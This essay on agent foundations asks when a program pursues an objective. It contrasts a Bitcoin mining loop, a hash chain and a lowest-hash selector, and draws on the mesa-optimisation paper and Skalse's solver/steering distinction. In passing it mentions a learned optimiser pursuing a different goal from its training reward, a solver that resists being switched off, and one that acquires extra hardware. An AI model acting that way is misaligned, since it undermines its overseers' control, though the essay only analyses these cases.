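# Optimisers and fixed-loop programs: when a program pursues an objective and when it only carries out a procedure

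## What it means for a program to have an objective

Some computer programs search for something, while others perform a set number of steps and stop. For example, a hash function turns any data into a number that nobody can, in practice, predict without computing it. A Bitcoin mining loop tries one number after another until it finds one that gives a low enough hash, while a hash chain applies a hash function a fixed number of times and returns the result. Most people would say that the mining loop is pursuing something and the hash chain is not, yet both are short loops of ordinary instructions that a processor executes in the same way. Whether there really is a difference, and what it consists of, is a question in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, and in the philosophy of mind, where it also concerns animals and simple machines.

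### Functions and the programs that compute them

An objective function is a rule that scores possible outputs or outcomes, so that some count as better than others. For example, the length of a delivery route is an objective function if shorter routes count as better. A utility function is an objective function that someone attributes to an agent and uses to explain or determine its choices. Route length becomes a utility function once someone says that the driver took a road because it made the trip shorter. An input-output function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a program computes, whatever steps it takes, and involves no scoring. Two programs that sort a list by different methods have the same input-output function.

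*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) makes a similar distinction between an agent's function and its program. The agent function *f* describes the agent from the outside, mapping everything it has perceived so far to the action it takes now. The agent program produces those actions and has an internal state. At each time step, the machine *M* that runs the program takes the current state and the latest percept and returns a new state and an action. A program *l* running on *M* implements the function *f* = Agent(*l*, *M*). Many programs can implement the same function, and some functions can't be implemented on a given machine because no program would run fast enough.

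Speed matters because the agent function specifies what the program does at every moment. A program produces a null action while it is still computing, so two programs that give the same answers at different speeds have the same input-output function but different agent functions. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would lose on time under tournament rules, even though it would choose the best moves.

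Russell and Subramanian define their utility function *U* over whole histories of the environment, and they treat it as external to the agent. It states the designer's problem. Some agents may contain a representation of *U*, "but this is by no means required". The value of a program *l* in an environment *E* is the utility of the history that its actions produce:

V(*l*, *M*, *E*) = U(effects(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*))

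This formula depends on the program only through its agent function, so it gives the same value to a program that works out its moves by search and to one that reads the same moves at the same speed from a stored table. A designer can use this value to compare programs, but it does not show whether a program has an objective of its own, since a designer can score any program by any standard.

### Searching for a high score

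*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Hubinger and colleagues needed this definition to ask when a trained neural network would itself start to optimise for something. Whether a system meets the definition depends on the algorithm it runs, and they state that input-output behaviour is not enough to decide. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

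The definition separates what a system is optimised *for* from what the system itself optimises. The procedure that trains a neural network to classify images is an optimiser, because it searches for parameter settings that give few errors, but the finished classifier generally is not. A trained network could also contain a search of its own, for instance if it predicted the outcomes of several plans and picked the most promising. The objective of that search might differ from the objective of the training procedure.

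Hubinger and colleagues use a maze-navigating agent to illustrate how a program's objective might differ from the one its designers reward. The designers reward the agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same scores. In a new maze, where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent might competently head for either. The designers' reward no longer determines which it chooses, because after training the agent's actions depend only on its own workings.

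Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Their definition is therefore a working assumption for studying trained networks, not an established account of what a goal is.

### Solving a problem and steering the surroundings

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, pointed out soon afterwards in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) that the word has two meanings. An optimiser can be a system that computes the answer to an optimisation problem, or one that pushes its environment in a certain direction. Skalse called these "optimizer_1" and "optimizer_2", though the names *solver* and *steering system* are easier to tell apart.

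His example of a solver is a program for linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. Asked to maximise 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are not negative, *a* is at most 3 and *a* + *b* is at most 4, such a program returns *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, for a score of 11. If its output of 3 and 1 were connected to the controls of a simulated world, there would be no reason to expect the program to steer that world towards any particular outcome, unless somebody made the connection in a particularly clever way.

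Skalse's example of the opposite case is a simple tabular reinforcement learner. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each combination of situation and action, adjusts each entry according to the rewards that follow, and tends to take the action with the highest entry. Over time it systematically pushes its environment towards rewarded states. Skalse holds that it does so without running any internal optimisation algorithm, which makes it a steering system and not a solver. This can be doubted, because picking the highest entry from a row of the table is a very short search through candidates for a high score, and the definition in Hubinger and colleagues sets no minimum length. The linear-program solver is therefore the clearer of his two examples.

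Readers of Skalse's post also asked whether every solver has something it maximises. A SAT solver tries to assign "true" or "false" to the variables of a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers do optimise, for instance by satisfying as many of the formula's clauses as they can. Another commenter suggested that a SAT solver might not be an optimiser if it guessed complete assignments at random until one worked, since it would keep no record of the best attempt so far. This is relevant to the mining loop, which also stops at the first number that passes rather than looking for the best.

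A commenter in the same discussion objected more radically that every solver is already a steering system. An algorithm is abstract mathematics, but running it takes a physical computer, whose parts change in a way that corresponds to the algorithm's steps. To produce a solution, the computer has to rearrange its own memory and circuits, which are part of the world. The commenter concluded that a so-called solver optimises a narrow slice of its environment, and that only good engineering keeps it within that slice.

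Skalse had partly anticipated the objection. He asked the reader to compare a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both affect the state of the machine they run on, but only the second works to keep that machine in a certain state. The first might still be the better solver, so the difference is not one of capability. Another commenter made the general point that a system must systematically bring about some state to count as optimising its surroundings, and that merely changing them is not enough. A computer that warms the room while it calculates is not necessarily aiming for a warm room.

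This seems right to me as an answer to the claim that the two senses are the same, but the objection survives in a weaker form. One participant imagined a solver that looks for the program that will produce its answer fastest, and that predicts each candidate's speed from its real effects. The winning candidate might use the network to acquire more hardware. The same participant noted that this problem goes away if the solver estimates speed by a fixed formula instead. Whether a solver also steers therefore depends on its particular design, including what its search takes into account and what happens to its output.

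### A utility function for every program

Suppose that someone drops the talk of search and steering and claims only that a program has a utility function which it maximises. The claim is then true of every program, and the proof takes a few lines. Let P be any program that returns an output P(*x*) for each input *x*. Define a scoring rule:

U(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* = P(*x*), and U(*x*, *y*) = 0 for every other *y*.

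For any input *x*, the highest possible score is 1, and only the output P(*x*) gets it. P always returns P(*x*), so it maximises U. The hash chain has a utility function of this type, and so does a program that prints "no" whatever the user types.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, showed that any agent that acts repeatedly can be described as a utility maximiser. Let A be the rule by which the agent picks each action from its earlier actions and observations. A history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one A would have picked at that point, and utility 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this utility behaves as the original agent does at every step. Dewey used this result to explain why he could not prove that all utility maximisers of the type he was studying share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. Any agent can be described as one of these maximisers, and agents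 in general share no such pattern.

The proof is correct, and it is useful because it shows that nobody can refute the utility formalism by producing an agent whose behaviour the formalism cannot represent. But since every possible program has a utility function in this sense, having one does not distinguish the mining loop from the hash chain, or either of them from a program full of errors.

The utility function also doesn't help to predict anything. One has to know what P does to write down its scoring rule, and one has to run P, or an equivalent program, to find out which output scores 1 on a new input. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, a memo on the limits of objective functions in ethics, set such cases aside for this reason. They grant that anything maximises the function that gives 1 to what actually happens and 0 to everything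 else, but they deny that this function is "optimizable" in any useful sense.

A program can also fail at an ordinary objective. If a programmer's mistake makes a sorting program always put the last two items in the wrong order, the program fails to meet the objective "the list should be in order". It still perfectly satisfies its own trivial utility function, and would do so even with ten more mistakes, because the function would change with each of them.

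P also maximises more than one utility function. For example, it maximises the function that gives every output a score of 0, since no other output scores higher. Anyone who refers to *the* utility function of a program is therefore relying on some further condition to choose among the candidates.

### What a further condition could look at

One kind of condition requires the objective to play some part in how the program works. Hubinger and colleagues impose such a condition by requiring an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. They accept that even a brick has an objective in the sense that its behaviour maximises something, but they call this trivial version "neither interesting nor useful". A commenter on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a forum post about their definition, guessed that they added "explicitly represented" to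 exclude trivial functions. The commenter proposed a looser test, under which it is enough that someone can work out the objective fairly directly by inspecting the process, without first simulating the whole run.

The looser test would admit programs whose objective appears nowhere in their code. The commenter's example is a single line of Python, `y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2`, which moves *y* closer to 1/√*x* each time it runs, if *y* starts close enough. With *x* = 4 and a starting value of 0.4, the line gives 0.472, then about 0.498, approaching 0.5. Repeating it shrinks the quantity |*x* − 1/*y*²| towards zero. A mathematician can recover that quantity from the formula, but the program never computes it.

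Other conditions concern how a system behaves across a range of situations, rather than how it works inside. In reply to the forum question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one contributor called the exact boundary an open research question. As a rough guide, the contributor suggested that a system is more like an optimiser the more successfully it converges on a target, whatever its starting conditions and the obstacles people put in its way. On this view, being an optimiser is a matter of degree. Skalse's steering systems also fit here, since they qualify by their effect on their surroundings.

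The condition may also lie in the observer's description of the program. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural and mechanistic definitions, then argues that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure of the system itself. On this view, someone who says that the mining loop seeks a low hash is recommending a way of describing the loop. A defender of the view still has to explain what makes one description better than another, because the trivial utility function fits every program without error.

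## A mining loop and a loop that hashes a fixed number of times

### Proof of work

In 1997 Adam Back proposed a way to make junk email harder to send in bulk. The sender's computer first has to solve a small puzzle tied to the recipient's address, which takes little computing for one email but a great deal for a million. The recipient's computer can check the answer almost at once. In *Hashcash*, Back (2002) calls the function behind such a puzzle a cost-function, meaning that its answer is easy to verify but takes as much computing to find as the puzzle's setter chooses. The answer is a proof of work, because nobody knows how to get one without doing the computing.

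Bitcoin, a payment system that runs without a bank, protects its records in the same way. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) describes a network of computers that collect payments into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block. To add a block, a computer keeps increasing a nonce inside it until the block's hash begins with enough zero bits, which other computers can check with a single hash. Anyone trying to change an old payment would have to redo this work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network.

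Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, returns a 256-bit number. The same data always gives the same number, but a small change to the data gives a number with no visible relation to the old one. *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer* (2019) explains that there is no known shortcut to finding a low hash, so miners try huge numbers of hashes.

"Enough zero bits" slightly simplifies the actual rule, which is that the hash must be below a target. *What is the Bitcoin proof-of-work problem?* illustrates the difference with a device that shows random six-digit numbers. Someone who needs a number below 2025 could wait for three leading zeros, but would then reject valid numbers such as 001500. The two rules are the same when the target is a power of two. For example, a 256-bit number is below 2^236 exactly when its first 20 bits are zero.

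### Three short programs

The three programs below are a worked example. They all use the same hash function, and each fits in a few lines.

Program A is the mining loop:

```
A(header, target):
    nonce = 0
    while hash(header, nonce) >= target:
        nonce = nonce + 1
    return nonce
```

Program B is the hash chain:

```
B(input):
    value = input
    repeat 1,000,000 times:
        value = hash(value)
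    return value
```

Program C tries a million nonces and returns the one with the lowest hash:

```
C(header):
    best_nonce = 0
    best_hash = hash(header, 0)
    for nonce = 1 to 999,999:
        h = hash(header, nonce)
        if h < best_hash:
            best_hash = h
            best_nonce = nonce
    return best_nonce
```

A simplifies real mining by letting the nonce grow without limit. Bitcoin's nonce has only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. When *What is the Bitcoin proof-of-work problem?* appeared, the target was near 2^176, so a miner needed about 2^80 trials. Mining software therefore also has to vary other data in the block, such as the order of the payments.

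### The numbers for an easy target

Suppose that the target is 2^236. Of the 2^256 possible hashes, one in 2^20 is below it, so each trial succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1,048,576. If hashes behave like random numbers, the number of trials *N* that A needs follows a geometric distribution, as *Pooling is not Favorable* (2021) notes for mining in general:

P(*N* = *n*) = (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) × *p*

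A always makes at least one trial. With probability 1 − *p* the first trial fails, and A has the same task left as before. The expected number of trials E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − *p*)E, which gives E = 1/*p* = 1,048,576.

Many runs are much shorter or longer than this. The chance that *n* trials in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 37%, or 1/e, for *n* = 1,048,576. Half of all runs finish within about 727,000 trials, while about one in 150 takes more than five times the average. These probabilities describe how runs vary from one header to another. A contains no randomness, so it returns the same nonce after the same number of trials each time it runs on the same header.

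C always makes a million trials, but its lowest hash varies from run to run. If each hash is treated as a random fraction between 0 and 1, the chance that all million are above *x* is (1 − *x*)^1,000,000, or roughly e^(−1,000,000*x*). The lowest hash therefore roughly follows an exponential distribution with an average of one millionth. *Optimal Strategic Mining Against Cryptographic Self-Selection in Proof-of-Stake* (2022) uses the same method to prove the general rule that the lowest of several independent exponential draws is also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of their rates. One millionth is about 2^−19.9, so C's lowest hash typically starts with about 20 zero bits. It starts with at least 18 in 98% of runs and at least 22 in 21%.

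| Program | Hashes computed | What it returns | Chance that the hash is below 2^236 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the mining loop | 1,048,576 on average | the first nonce that passes | 100% |
| B, the hash chain | always 1,000,000 | the last hash | about one in a million |
| C | always 1,000,000 | the nonce with the lowest hash | 61% |

B does as much hashing as C and about as much as A, but its output is no more likely to be low than the hash of a random sentence.

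### A comparison that decides what comes back

The form of the loop does not explain the difference between A and B. A runs until something happens and B runs a set number of times, but C also runs a set number of times and still picks out a low hash. A programmer could also write B with a "while" that continues as long as a counter is below 1,000,000, without changing what the program does.

Every mining loop contains a fixed loop. SHA-256 applies one scrambling step 64 times, so each trial in A runs a small program of B's type from beginning to end. Bitcoin applies SHA-256 twice, so its hash is a chain of length two.

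Back's classification of cost-functions groups the programs differently, by running time. A fixed-cost function takes a set amount of computing, while a probabilistic one takes a predictable amount on average, but the actual amount depends on luck. Back compares the unbounded probabilistic kind to tossing a coin until it lands heads, which could in theory take forever. Program A is in one group, and B and C are in the other. The classification is useful to someone designing a puzzle, but it separates the two programs that look for a low hash.

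Whether several computers can share the work is a more promising test, but it groups A with C only by accident. Each hash in B needs the result of the previous one, so the hashes must be computed in sequence. Trials in A and C do not depend on each other, so a thousand computers could each take a share of the nonces. If B were changed to remember the lowest value in its chain and return it at the end, it would pick out a low hash but still have to run in sequence. If C were changed to return the sum of its million hashes, a thousand computers could still share the work, but nothing in the program would favour one nonce over another.

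These two changes show that the comparison matters. C and its adding version compute the same million hashes in the same order and take about the same time, but C compares the hashes and uses the result to choose which nonce to return. A does the same, except that it compares each hash with the target instead of the best hash so far. B makes no such comparison, and each value it computes replaces the last, whether it is high or low.

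The comparison in C rarely changes the best nonce. The *k*th hash is the lowest so far with probability 1/*k*, and adding these probabilities from *k* = 2 to *k* = 1,000,000 shows that C replaces its best nonce about 13.4 times on average in a million trials. Without these replacements, C would return an ordinary hash instead of a one-in-a-million hash.

B is not a selector, even though it also makes a comparison. To repeat a step 1,000,000 times, the processor has to compare a counter with 1,000,000, and this decides which link of the chain B returns. But the comparison never involves the links themselves. It comes out the same way for every input, and the position of the returned link is fixed before the program starts. In A and C, the choice depends on the candidate's hash, which is the property that the score is about. If comparing a counter were enough, every program that stops would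 be a selector, and calling a program one would be as uninformative as giving it the trivial utility function that fits every program.

Even a one-line program that returns the larger of two numbers selects in this sense, and so does one that searches a list for the name "Smith". Few people would say that either program pursues a goal. The comparison explains why A and C differ from B, but it does not show that A has a goal in any richer sense.

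### Passing a threshold and finding the best

A returns the first nonce it finds whose hash is below the target, while C returns the nonce with the lowest hash among the million it tries. The hash A stops at is equally likely to be any value below the target, so on average it is half the target. The next nonce might have a far lower hash, but A never computes it. C would compute that hash before returning anything, provided the nonce was among its million.

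The same contrast exists for other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. *On Replacing Cryptopuzzles with Useful Computation in Blockchain Proof-of-Work Protocols* (Merlina, Garrett and Vitenberg, 2024) defines this as an optimisation problem and then turns it into a threshold problem, in which any route no longer than a given length is valid. A solver for the threshold version can also find the shortest route if someone keeps lowering the limit until no route passes. A's user could do the same by setting the target to the hash of each passing nonce and running A again.

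One can also describe a threshold as an objective function with two values. A nonce scores 1 if its hash is below the target and 0 otherwise, and A returns a nonce with the highest possible score. A then differs from C in its scoring, since all passing nonces tie for A, while C ranks nonces strictly from the lowest hash to the highest.

But another objective function also fits A. Because A counts upwards from 0, it returns the *smallest* nonce that passes, so one could say that it minimises the nonce, subject to the hash being below the target. Both descriptions match every output of A, so to prefer the first, one has to look at the program or its use. The code compares hashes with the target and never compares two nonces, and a Bitcoin miner could start counting anywhere without any loss.

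A single program can contain both kinds of selection. *Mining Bitcoins with Natural Computing Algorithms* (Samwel, 2014), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, gives pseudocode for a miner that records a "best" nonce. Its outer loop stops when a hash falls below the target or when it reaches a maximum number of trials. With an easy target the miner behaves much like A, and with an impossible one it always uses up its trials, as C does.

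### Searching without guidance

Samwel's thesis also raises the question of whether mining is an optimisation problem. He wrote it as one, in which the task is to find the 32-bit nonce that gives the lowest double hash when the rest of the block is fixed. He then treated the hash function as a black box, which a program can query but not inspect, and tried three methods that work well on other black-box problems.

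The first method was simulated annealing. The program flips some bits of its current best nonce and keeps the result if its hash is lower. It sometimes keeps a worse result too, and a setting called the temperature controls how often. The second was a genetic algorithm, which holds a population of nonces, mixes the bits of two good ones and then flips a few bits at random. The third was a genetic algorithm that also penalised nonces for resembling each other. Each run took about ten minutes and computed fifty million hashes using the header of the first Bitcoin block.

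Neither genetic algorithm produced clearly lower hashes than random guessing, and both took longer. Annealing did almost as well as random guessing at high temperatures but worse at low temperatures, especially when it flipped few bits. This is probably because it kept testing the same nonces. If each of 32 bits flips with probability 1/32, (31/32)^32, or 36%, of the new nonces are identical to the old one, and hashing them again gives the same result.

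One annealing run found the nonce that had originally solved the block. Samwel attributed this to luck, which is plausible because fifty million random guesses have about a 1.2% chance of including any particular 32-bit nonce, and he made dozens of runs.

The experiment used one header and ten runs for each setting, so it could not have detected a small advantage. The better reason to expect no advantage is that cryptographers have looked for weaknesses in SHA-256 for years without finding a useful one, though nobody has proved that none exists. *Questions related to Bitcoin and other Informational Money* (2013) lists the difficulty of the mining problem as a mathematical statement for which "no proof is known".

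If the hash function works as intended, a failed trial provides no information about where to look next. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which uses hash puzzles to test whether a processor is busy, describes the waiting time as memoryless, meaning that the expected time remaining does not depend on the time already spent. After a million failures, A still needs 1,048,576 more trials on average. The same is true of Pearl, a newer currency whose miners multiply matrices and hash the results, according to Basu (2026) in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*. Basu concludes that a learning algorithm could not discover which matrices give lower hashes, because every attempt has the same chance regardless of what the matrices contain or what happened before.

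The designers of these systems want this property. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) calls it being "progress-free" and requires it of any proof of work for a currency. If miners could build up progress towards a block, the fastest one would tend to win every block. Without such progress, a miner with a tenth of the computing power wins about a tenth of the blocks. *The Gap Game* (2018) points out that a miner who switches to the next block when another miner's block arrives has the same chances as before.

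Unlike hash trials, the steps of ordinary optimisation build on earlier results. If a delivery driver swaps two stops on a good route, the new route is usually about as long, so good routes help in finding better ones. At each step in training a neural network, the slope of the error determines how the network's settings change. *Optimization-based Proof of Useful Work* (2024) proposes a currency whose miners do both types of work. A miner first improves a solution to a practical problem until it beats the current record, then makes hash trials to earn the right to add a block. In the paper, "optimizing" refers only to the first activity.

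On this usage, A and C don't optimise, but whether the word applies to a program then depends on the function that the program happens to search. Suppose someone replaces the hash in C with the formula (nonce − 500,000)². The program still tries a million nonces, compares each score with the best so far and returns the best nonce, which is now 500,000. The scores fall steadily up to 500,000 and rise steadily after it, which could guide a search, but C doesn't use this pattern. It selects a nonce in the same way as before, and only its scoring function has changed. It would be strange to say that C had become an optimiser, or that it had failed to find the best nonce because it searched inefficiently.

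Finding the lowest hash among a million nonces is an optimisation problem, and C solves it exactly without learning from its trials. With a good hash function, learning from them would not help. Miners can still make each trial cheaper. Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013), in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining*, found ways to avoid part of the computation in SHA-256 and estimated that these save miners tens of millions of dollars a year in electricity. A miner who uses them makes more guesses for the same money, but each guess is no more likely to succeed.

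A is a harder case than C because it keeps nothing from a failed trial except the next number to try. C keeps its best hash so far, which roughly halves each time the number of trials doubles. Those who think an optimiser must make progress could therefore accept C and reject A, just as the commenter on Skalse's post rejected a SAT solver that guesses at random. But the definition in Hubinger and colleagues requires only a search and an explicit objective, and A has both, since it searches through a list of nonces and compares each hash with the target.

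### Changing what the loop looks for

A's user can give it a new goal by changing only the target. If the target changes from 2^236 to 2^235, A looks for 21 leading zero bits instead of 20, and the expected number of trials doubles. Bitcoin depends on being able to adjust the target this way. In Nakamoto's design, the difficulty follows a moving average of the number of blocks per hour, so the puzzle becomes harder when miners add blocks too quickly, and the mining software carries on with the new target.

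Lowering the target only makes the same goal stricter, but other changes give A a different goal. Suppose A compares the first 20 bits of the hash with one of 1,048,576 possible patterns, instead of comparing the whole hash with a target. Changing the pattern from all zeros to all ones makes A search for a very high hash instead of a very low one, and the search takes the same number of trials on average.

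Hashcash went through a change of this type. In Back's original version, the sender looked for a hash whose first bits matched those of another hash, which depended on the recipient. Hal Finney and Thomas Boschloo independently suggested matching a fixed pattern instead, and zeros are a convenient choice. This halved the computation needed to check an answer, but the sender still tried values until one matched.

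This property is called retargetability, and a system has it if a small change can give it a different goal while leaving its competence intact. B doesn't seem to have it. If someone changes its count from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001, B returns a different number that looks unrelated to the old one. The change doesn't make B better or worse at anything, and there is no task B is competent at both before and after it.

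B does have such a task, namely computing a given link of the chain. It used to compute link 1,000,000 and now computes link 1,000,001, both without error. But the constant in B sets the number of steps, while the pattern in A sets a condition on the result and leaves open which nonce will satisfy it. A different search could use the same pattern, starting from a random nonce or running on a thousand machines, and any nonce it returned would be acceptable. B's count determines a single value, so there is nothing to search for.

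The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the result of a fixed series of steps can sometimes be described without mentioning the steps. Back discusses a time-lock puzzle whose solver must repeatedly raise a number to a power. Whoever set the puzzle knows a secret about the numbers and can reach the same value by a short cut, so the value can be described without referring to the solver's long route. But the solver still computes one number after another and never rejects any for having the wrong properties, so changing the number of steps does not redirect a search.

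### The loop's objective and the owner's

People usually mine because they want money. Nakamoto's design gives the creator of each block some new coins, which Nakamoto compares to gold miners spending resources to bring gold into circulation. But A has no representation of the owner's goal. It contains no variable for coins, prices or electricity bills, and only compares a hash with a target. The owner may not know the loop's objective either, since according to Courtois and colleagues, most miners don't know what their machines are computing.

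The loop and the purpose of the person running it can also vary separately. The sender of an email who uses Hashcash runs nearly the same loop as a Bitcoin miner, but wants to deliver a message and earns nothing from the search. A Pearl miner wants money, as a Bitcoin miner does, but runs a loop that multiplies matrices. Pearl's promoters claimed that this work would also run AI models. Basu found no sign of code for this in the dominant mining program, which appears to fill its matrices with random numbers. Miners have no financial reason to include the AI work, because random matrices pass the test as easily as useful ones and leaving it out makes mining cheaper.

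By Basu's figures, an RTX 3090, a graphics processor that cost about $0.20 an hour to rent, earned about 0.26 Pearl coins an hour. At the peak price of $1.70 a coin, this was a return of 121% on the rent. At $0.76 it was a loss of 1%, and at $0.10 it would have been a loss of 87%. A sensible owner would mine at $1.70 and stop at $0.10, but the loop makes the same comparisons at any price for as long as the machine is on.

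An owner could also automate this decision. Dividing the rent by the hourly earnings gives a break-even price of about $0.77, and a second program could check the market every hour and start the mining loop only when the price is higher. The price would then determine whether the machine mines, but the choice of a nonce would still depend only on the hash and the target.

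## Whether the objective can be removed from the mining loop

Suppose the comparison with the target gives the mining loop its objective. If another program can do the same job without the comparison, the objective may only be an accident of how somebody wrote the code.

### Storing the answers

The search is easy to remove when the loop only ever runs on one header. Suppose that the target is 2^236, as before, and that the first nonce to pass for this header is 813,204. The mining loop then does the same as this program:

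```
return 813204
```

The short program contains no hash function or target, and has a utility function only in the trivial sense. Programmers call this way of shortening a program partial evaluation. If they know some of a program's inputs in advance, they can use a tool to run every step that depends only on those inputs and write a new program with the remaining steps. For example, a loop that computes *x*^*n* by repeated multiplication becomes *x* · *x* · *x* once *n* is fixed at 3. If they know all the inputs, the new program only has to output the answer.

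Miners use a milder form of partial evaluation. SHA-256 processes data in pieces of 64 bytes. A Bitcoin header is 80 bytes long and the nonce is in the last four, so the first piece is the same for every nonce. Mining software hashes that piece once and starts each trial from the stored result, which saves about a third of the work. The comparison with the target stays in the program, because the software still has to find out which nonce passes.

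To produce the one-line program, the tool had to run the mining loop. It computed 813,205 hashes and compared each one with the target before the short program existed. The result is like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues, whose designer did all the searching. (Whether a program without any input could have a goal at all is a separate question.)

A real miner receives headers that nobody knows in advance, so a table that replaces the mining loop would have to store a nonce for every possible header. Apart from the nonce, a header has 76 bytes, or 608 bits, so the table would need 2^608 entries. It would give the same output as the loop on every input without hashing anything.

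Each entry in the table would be short. The chance that a header's first *n* nonces all fail is about e^(−*n*/2^20), which drops to one in 2^608 when *n* is about 442 million, so the largest nonce in the table is probably near 442 million and would fit in 29 bits. But the table would need 2^608 entries, or about 10^183, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Filling the table would also take about a million hashes per entry.

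A table of past winning nonces would be much smaller. Bitcoin has produced fewer than a million blocks since 2009, so at four bytes per nonce the table would fit in four megabytes. It would contain the winning nonce for every past block but would not help find the next one. *Quantum Multi-Solution Bernoulli Search with Applications to Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Security* (2020) models mining as a chain of puzzles in which the hash found at one step is an input to the next, so nobody can write down the next puzzle until somebody has solved the current one.

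### How many hashes a program needs

Stored answers work only for headers that somebody has already searched. A small program might still succeed on new headers if it could calculate a good nonce directly, and for some scoring functions this is easy. Suppose the header is a whole number and (nonce − header)² replaces hash(header, nonce) in the mining loop, with a target of 1. The loop still counts up from 0 and compares each score with the target, but it always returns the header itself. The program `return header` always gives the same output as the loop without making any comparisons. The objective can therefore sometimes be removed from a loop of this form without changing what it returns.

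The shortcut can also be hidden. *Stronger difficulty notions for client puzzles and denial-of-service-resistant protocols* (Stebila, Kuppusamy et al., 2011) discusses a puzzle in which a server chooses one of 2^*k* secret keys, uses it to compute a value *x*, and publishes φ(*x*), where φ is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The client has to find an input that gives the published result, which takes about 2^*k* trials. But a client that uses those trials to find the key can compute every later answer directly, so *n* puzzles take about 2^*k* + *n* steps instead of *n* × 2^*k*. A short program that contains the key can then solve new puzzles without rejecting any candidates.

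Cryptographers use the random oracle model to argue that mining has no such shortcut. They imagine the hash function as a box that holds an independent random 256-bit number for every possible input. A program can learn one of these numbers only by submitting its input, which counts as one query, and the numbers it has already seen provide no information about the rest.

Suppose that a program receives a new header, makes at most *q* queries and then names a nonce. Each query about an untried nonce has a chance of 2^−20 of passing, whatever happened before, so all the queries fail with probability at least (1 − 2^−20)^*q*. If they do, the program can still name a nonce that it hasn't tried, and this guess also has a chance of 2^−20. The program therefore fails with probability at least (1 − 2^−20)^(*q* + 1), which gives

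P(success) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2^−20)^(*q* + 1).

The limit is about one in a million with no queries, about 0.1% with 1,000 and about 9% with 100,000, and it reaches 50% at about 727,000. The mining loop reaches exactly this limit if its user stops it after *q* failures and allows it one more guess, so no program can do better with the same number of queries.

Groza and Warinschi, in *Cryptographic Puzzles and DoS Resilience, Revisited*, prove a similar result for the Hashcash puzzle. They call a puzzle optimal if no method of solving it beats the one supplied with it by more than a negligible amount, and they show that Hashcash is optimal in the random oracle model. Their bound adds two small terms to the success rate of the plain loop. One, about 2^−20 here, allows for a final guess. The other allows for a repeated puzzle, whose old answer an attacker could reuse. For an attacker with a million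 solved puzzles and 256-bit puzzle numbers, a feasible lookup table would therefore add only about 10^−65.

Stebila and colleagues earlier gave a simpler bound of (*q* + 1)/2^20 for a single puzzle. Groza and Warinschi criticise it as very loose. At 1,048,575 queries it allows a success rate of 100%, while the true figure is 63%. The difference matters for setting a puzzle's difficulty, but not much here, because even the looser bound requires more than 524,000 queries for a 50% chance of success.

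A program also has to use the results of its queries. If it made a million queries and then returned a nonce that didn't depend on the results, it would succeed about once in a million runs. Any small program that regularly succeeds on new headers must therefore evaluate candidates and use the results to choose which one to return.

A miner's queries are alternatives to one another, whereas each link of a hash chain is needed to compute the next. The need for many hashes does not by itself distinguish the mining loop from the hash chain, because in the random oracle model, computing the millionth link of a new chain also takes about a million queries.

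Quantum computers weaken the bound but don't remove it. A quantum query can test many nonces in one combined step, although the computer can't read all the results. *Generalized Hybrid Search and Applications to Blockchain and Hash Function Security* (2023) shows that a program making *c* ordinary queries and *s* quantum ones succeeds with probability at most *p*(2√*c* + 2*s* + 1)², where *p* is the chance that a single nonce passes. With *p* = 2^−20 and only quantum queries, this allows even odds after 362 queries, instead of 727,000 ordinary ones. Each quantum query still tests whether the hash is below the target.

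### What the bound assumes

SHA-256 is a short public formula, not a random function, so a program can examine it as well as run it. Someone could write the condition "the hash is below the target" as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, which can rule out whole groups of nonces by reasoning about partly determined values. If this ever took much less computation than trying nonces, the bound would not hold for SHA-256, though the solver's input would still state the target. Cryptographers routinely substitute a real hash function for the random one. Pietrzak (2018), in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, does this with SHA-256 and notes that his guarantees then hold only against attackers with limited computing power. For mining, the case for treating SHA-256 as random is still that many people have looked for a shortcut and found none.

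The bound also applies only to evaluation and doesn't limit how the code is organised. The target and the comparison are easy to identify in the three-line version of the mining loop, but a different program could spread the same test over its whole circuit. Mining chips already do this to some extent. Bitcoin's leading zeros come from a part of the hash that is known after 61 of the 64 steps in the final round of SHA-256, so a chip can reject most nonces without finishing their hashes. A chip that does this has no separate stage for scoring complete hashes.

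This is a problem for any definition that requires an "explicitly represented" objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' does. The bound shows that the results of evaluation must affect the output, but a program can meet this requirement without having a single part that could be labelled "objective" and removed. The chip and the three-line loop reject the same nonces for the same reason, so it would be less odd to say that the objective is easier to find in the loop than to say that only the loop has one.

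### Finding an answer and checking it

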